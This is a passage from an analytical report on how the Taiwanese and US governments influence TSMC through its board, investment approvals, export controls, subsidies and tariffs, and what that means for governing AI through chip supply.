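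The two investments come to at most $1 billion, about 2.4% of the capital spending the board approved the same day. TSMC's purchase of Anthropic shares is part of a $26 billion private placement whose other investors are Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft. TSMC is investing the least of the seven, according to Newtalk's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026), and its share of the placement is under 2%, too little to give it any real control over Anthropic.

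The board approved a similar investment at a special meeting in September 2023, when it agreed to spend up to $100 million on shares in the chip designer Arm, also at the offering price, as TSMC (2023) announced. But Arm is part of the chip industry, and most of TSMC's earlier investments were in companies that might become its customers. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told reporters in Japan on 13 November that the new stakes would strengthen the AI ecosystem TSMC belongs to, Newtalk reports.

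The decision matters more for TSMC's neutrality than for its finances. Chip designers have trusted TSMC with their plans partly because it doesn't compete with them and has rarely invested heavily in them. Anthropic and OpenAI are now both developing their own chips, so TSMC could be dividing scarce capacity between companies it part-owns and companies it doesn't. Some Taiwanese commentators cited by IO+ think closer ties to AI developers could benefit TSMC by making it less dependent on Nvidia and giving it more bargaining power over prices and capacity.

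### Who may have to leave in 2027

TSMC does not limit how many terms a director may serve, but it must follow Taiwan's rules for independent directors. Taiwanese regulators plan to limit all independent directors of listed companies to three consecutive terms, starting with elections in 2027. If the stock exchange applies the limit as planned, Bonfield and Splinter will have to leave the board that year, after 25 and 12 years respectively. Gavrielov will probably have to leave too, depending on whether the partial term he began in 2019 counts. Reif will have served two terms, and Burns, Elsenhans and Lin one each, so all four could stand again.

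The audit and compensation committees would both lose their chairs, and Burns would be the only remaining member of the compensation committee. The nominating committee would lose nobody. Its members, including Wei and Lin, would choose candidates for up to three of the seven independent seats, and they already began in 2025 by discussing the selection criteria, the timetable and the search. If the board follows the same calendar as in 2024, it will approve its slate in February 2027, and shareholders will be able to nominate rivals in April. The limit doesn't apply to the three ordinary seats, so Wei, Tseng and the NDF can all stand again.

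## What governments can make TSMC do, with and without shares

A government can try to influence TSMC through the company's board. It can also use powers that don't require shares, such as permits, export licences, tariffs and subsidies. People who argue about whether governments control TSMC often have different powers in mind.

When TSMC promised another $100 billion for its Arizona factories in March 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said, "You're seeing the power of Donald Trump's presidency," according to the White House's *Another Historic Investment Secured Under President Trump* (2025). Morris Chang had told the Brookings Institution in 2022 that TSMC went to Arizona at the US government's urging. Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang, accused the Taiwanese government in 2025 of handing TSMC to Trump as a protection fee.

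In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state can cut rivals off from a network if it has jurisdiction over an essential hub, whoever owns the hub. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that governments can find out who is getting advanced AI chips and withhold them from some buyers because very few companies can make them.

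Sceptics of government influence over TSMC point out that the NDF has 6.38% of the shares and one director in ten, and that the US government has no seat. Taiwan's economics minister, J.W. Kuo, told reporters in January 2025 that "private businesses should make their own business decisions" (Taipei Times, 2025). The economist Lee Wen-chieh says the ministry denied any involvement after TSMC's pledge that March, and thinks TSMC bargained from a weaker position because its government took no part in the talks (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions*, 2025).

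Discussing a possible Chinese invasion, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad. That dependence also gives the United States much of its power over the company.

A government can have little power over TSMC through a small stake and a lot through the law, so both sides can be right. It is harder to tell whether governments have made TSMC do anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

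### Taiwan decides what may go abroad

Taiwan's main legal power over TSMC concerns where it builds. Article 22 of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), as amended that May, requires companies to get the ministry's approval before investing in certain countries, industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry can refuse, or attach conditions, if an investment:

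- affects national security;
- harms Taiwan's economic development;
- affects the government's compliance with treaties;
- comes from a company with an unresolved major labour dispute that arose from breaking labour law.

If one of these problems appears later, the ministry can order the company to correct it and, in serious cases, to withdraw the investment. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the earlier version of the article only required approval for investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million).

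An order to stop or withdraw an investment is a greater threat to TSMC than the fines, which are tiny for a company of its size. Under the amendment in *產業創新條例增訂第六十七條之三條文* (2025), published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, a company that invests without approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million. If it then ignores an order to stop or withdraw, it can be fined up to NT$10 million, about $300,000, each time.

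The legislature let the cabinet decide when Article 22 would take effect and left the ministry to specify the countries, technologies and amounts. Chen Yen-po, a lawyer, told Focus Taiwan that the ministry had still not updated its regulations as of November 2025.

The statute doesn't mention any particular chipmaking process either. Chipmakers name each generation of process by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Under Taiwan's "N-1" policy, overseas plants must be at least one generation behind TSMC's best process in Taiwan.

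Officials have described this policy inconsistently. Kuo once told legislators that TSMC could not currently make 2nm chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*. But in January 2025 he dismissed such limits as "old-time rules". When the legislature passed the amendment that April, Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that it was essentially about TSMC and that N-1 would apply, according to Heise's *Now official*.

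Officials later described a stricter "N-2" version, with a gap of two generations. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister, said as an example that a 1.2nm or 1.4nm process in Taiwan would allow 1.6nm production abroad, according to 3DTested. That gap could be counted as one generation or two, so officials have a lot of room for interpretation.

The ministry nevertheless cleared the first Arizona plant in December 2020, and by September 2026 it had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That total included the $20 billion that TSMC's board agreed in May to put into Arizona, which the ministry took about seven weeks to approve.

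The ministry has approved about a sixth of TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona. It can still object to later stages, although the Arizona subsidiary could pay for some of the work from its own profits.

The ministry also reviews which process a plant will use. TSMC had permission for a second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, but needed new approval to use its 3nm process there, which it got in March 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026).

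The latest Arizona pledge, in July 2026, includes four more factories for 2nm and newer processes. The cabinet said it respected TSMC's expansion and would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The expansion is compatible with that goal if TSMC has a newer process running in Taiwan by the time the Arizona factories open.

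TSMC also needs the state's help to grow at home, where it plans 13 more plants. The cabinet is securing land, water and electricity for them. TSMC leases land for several of its factories from state-run science parks, in some cases until 2044, according to the contracts listed in the *Form 20-F*. Control of land and utilities gives the government ways to make things difficult for TSMC without refusing an investment.

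None of this depends on the NDF's shares. In March 2025 Chin-Ching Liu, then the fund's representative on TSMC's board, told legislators that N-1 would apply to the new American investment (TVBS News, 2025). But he was speaking as a minister, and the economics ministry makes the decision. Ming-Hsin Kung, an earlier NDF representative, has since become economics minister, which gives him more say over Arizona than he had as one of ten directors.

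### US export controls decide who may buy

Washington has no stake in TSMC, but it has repeatedly stopped the company from selling to particular customers. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to chips that foreign factories make for the Chinese company Huawei using American equipment or software. TSMC can't run its factories without American equipment, so it needed a US licence to keep supplying Huawei from Taiwan. It stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020.

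TSMC gave up Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. Other customers soon took the capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew in 2020. But TSMC had no commercial reason to drop Huawei when it did, which makes this the clearest case of a government changing what TSMC does.

In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States added controls on advanced computing chips for China. How well these rules work depends on how well TSMC knows its customers. In 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC had supplied matching chips to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped shipments after the discovery. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on 7nm or newer processes, Reuters reported that November. Reuters also reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion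 or more.

Washington responded by requiring chip manufacturers to do more checks. Under rules issued in January 2025, TSMC may need a licence to ship chips made on 16nm or newer processes anywhere in the world, unless it meets certain conditions. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026), a further rule in November 2026 stops manufacturers from relying on a customer's own figures for a chip's performance.

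TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, who must now prove that their chips comply. The pause could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars as well as AI. According to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, penalties for export violations have been rising while government training for exporters has slowed. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to pause shipments before checking whether they comply.

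*US Chip Rules Put Samsung, TSMC China Shipments Under Scrutiny* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Samsung also paused shipments to China, but the article is from a cryptocurrency news site and the claim needs better confirmation. If it is right, two companies with very different owners reacted to the same rule in the same way, which suggests that ownership hardly mattered.

TSMC also needs American permission to receive American equipment at its factory in Nanjing, China. The Commerce Department had authorised the factory to receive it without separate licences, an authorisation TSMC described to investors as permanent. In 2025 the department withdrew the authorisation, effective at the end of the year. TSMC announced in January 2026 that it had received an annual licence instead, so it now needs approval every year.

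China has tried to discourage multinationals from complying with foreign rules. A law it adopted in January 2021 lets Chinese companies sue them for losses caused by that compliance. TSMC said in April 2025 that such measures had not materially affected its results. Beijing could make it harder for TSMC to run its Nanjing factory, but losing American equipment would threaten nearly everything TSMC makes.

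### Subsidies, tariffs and the Intel request

The United States has used money and tariffs to influence where TSMC builds. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking, the Commerce Department agreed preliminary terms with TSMC in April 2024 for up to $6.6 billion in grants. TSMC announced a third Arizona factory at the same time, according to a copy of its press release posted by chang-louis (2024). This took the planned investment above $65 billion, so the grants would cover about a tenth of it.

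The two sides signed the final award that November. TSMC receives the money as it meets construction and production targets. It agreed to share any unexpectedly high profits from the project with the government and, with some exceptions, not to buy back its shares for five years. The act itself restricts expansion of advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. These terms bind TSMC more directly than a small shareholding would, but only in the areas they cover.

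Trump said companies like TSMC didn't need federal tax incentives and threatened high tariffs on imported chips instead, Fortune (2025) reported when TSMC made its $100 billion pledge. The pledge raised the planned investment to $165 billion, so the original grant was equal to 4% of the total.

Early in 2025 US officials also encouraged TSMC to help Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, possibly by taking a stake in its factories or running them. TSMC would have had to share staff and know-how with a rival. No law required it to rescue Intel, and it did not do so. In April, C.C. Wei told investors that TSMC was not discussing any joint venture, technology licence or technology transfer with another company.

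Taiwan's government refused another request that autumn. Washington wanted enough chip production moved to the United States to cover half of American demand. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan would not agree, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips to Be Made* (2025).

The American and Taiwanese governments reached a trade deal in January 2026 that rewards companies for building in America. While a Taiwanese company builds a chip plant there, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned output without paying the special tariffs that the president can put on chips for national security reasons. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year, for example, could import 250,000 free of these tariffs. Once the plant is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times. The value of the exemption depends on how high the tariffs are and what they cover. Lutnick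 has said a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its U.S. investment plan, bringing the total to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) calls this a result of the trade deal. In the same press release, Wei thanks the administration but says the investment is "to support the strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". The same day, TSMC raised its total spending budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Demand for AI chips was clearly a large part of the reason for the increases, though the tariff exemption may have influenced how much of the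 new capacity went to Arizona.

### What a US stake would take

In August 2025 Lutnick considered taking shares in chipmakers in return for their subsidies, and Reuters named TSMC as one possible target. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the US government a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, which came from grants Intel had already been promised. But an American official told the Wall Street Journal that the US government had no plans to seek shares in companies that were increasing their US investments, such as TSMC.

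The same exchange would have bought less than 0.7% of TSMC for $6.6 billion, because the company was worth roughly $1 trillion at the time. That stake would have been about a tenth of the NDF's, and too small to let its holder nominate a director or put a proposal to the annual meeting. A 10% stake would have cost around $100 billion.

Taiwan could also have refused a stake that large. A foreigner needs approval to acquire 10% or more of a listed company in a single investment, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *有關經濟部辦理外國人及華僑來臺投資審查業務範圍說明* (2024). Applications to invest in science park companies, such as TSMC, go to the park's administration. The law on foreign investment, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, bars foreigners from industries where their investment could harm national security.

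Since June 2026, foreign investors registering to buy Taiwanese shares have had to disclose any plan to nominate directors, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *修正華僑及外國人與大陸地區投資人申請投資國內有價證券或從事國內期貨交易登記作業要點及相關登記表* (2026). TSMC's current articles don't allow enough new shares for it to issue a 10% stake.

With 10% of the shares, the US government would cast 12.5% of the votes at a meeting with 80% turnout. That could win it one of the three ordinary board seats, since the NDF has one with a smaller stake. If it held a slightly larger stake entirely as ADSs, it could also direct the votes of the whole ADS block on everything except director elections.

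The US government got no board seat in the Intel deal and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A similar stake in TSMC would have given Washington a share of the profits but far less influence over sales than its export controls already provide.

### Would TSMC have done it anyway?

| Case | What the government used | TSMC's own commercial interest | Evidence of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
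| Newest process stays in Taiwan | Investment approvals | Its main research teams are there | Weak |
| End of sales to Huawei, 2020 | US export controls | Keep a major customer | Strong |
| Arizona pledges, 2025 and 2026 | Tariff threats and a trade deal | Build near American customers | Mixed |
| Help for Intel, 2025 | Informal pressure | Avoid helping a rival | Little sign of it |

A government's power over TSMC is easiest to judge when the two want different things. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei when American law required it to, but it didn't invest in Intel when American officials could only ask. Taiwan's technology policy hasn't been tested this way, because TSMC already has good reasons to start each new process near its engineers. If TSMC wanted to start its newest process in Arizona first and the ministry refused, that would be much better evidence of the government's power.

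The Arizona pledges are especially hard to interpret. *An Exploration of Co-opetition in Semiconductor Industry* (Lin, 2026), a master's thesis at National Chengchi University, concludes that TSMC chose to invest in Arizona and Japan as its own strategy. But a company that expects a tariff may invest early to avoid it, so the threat of a tariff can change what the company does even if no government imposes one. Plants in Arizona may also have become profitable partly because tariffs make the alternative expensive.

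Private influence is harder still to rule out. Ministers can phone the chairman, and some directors know officials in Taipei or Washington well. TSMC doesn't publish its boardroom discussions or explain how it divides capacity among customers. The lack of a recorded order from the NDF is therefore only weak evidence that the state stays out of TSMC's decisions. Governments' legal power over TSMC is better documented, partly because laws and licences leave more written records.

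### What this means for governing AI through chips

Governments don't need to own TSMC to govern AI through chip supply. A rule that denies advanced chips to certain buyers can work through export licences, and the Huawei case shows that TSMC will obey such a rule even at real cost. Requiring TSMC to check customers or report large orders would be a modest extension of what the United States already asks of it.

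Governments can block a sale with export controls, but making TSMC produce chips for someone is much harder. Export controls can't force TSMC to give a public research project priority over Nvidia. The closest thing to such a power is the Taiwanese government's old contractual right to some of TSMC's capacity, but TSMC's existing commitments to customers come first, and most of its newest capacity may already be promised.

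Enforcement also has to continue after the chips leave the factory. TSMC knew Sophgo as a customer, but Sophgo's chips still ended up with Huawei. Resellers can move finished servers without TSMC's involvement, so Taiwan is planning prison terms of up to five years for illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

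A plan that relies on TSMC also relies on the US and Taiwanese governments. The United States can restrict TSMC's sales and Taiwan can restrict its overseas factories, but neither government can easily make the other use its powers. As more production moves to Arizona, the United States will gain direct legal authority over a larger share of it, and Taiwan will lose some of its bargaining power. Taiwanese officials therefore have a reason to slow the move, apart from any concern about AI.
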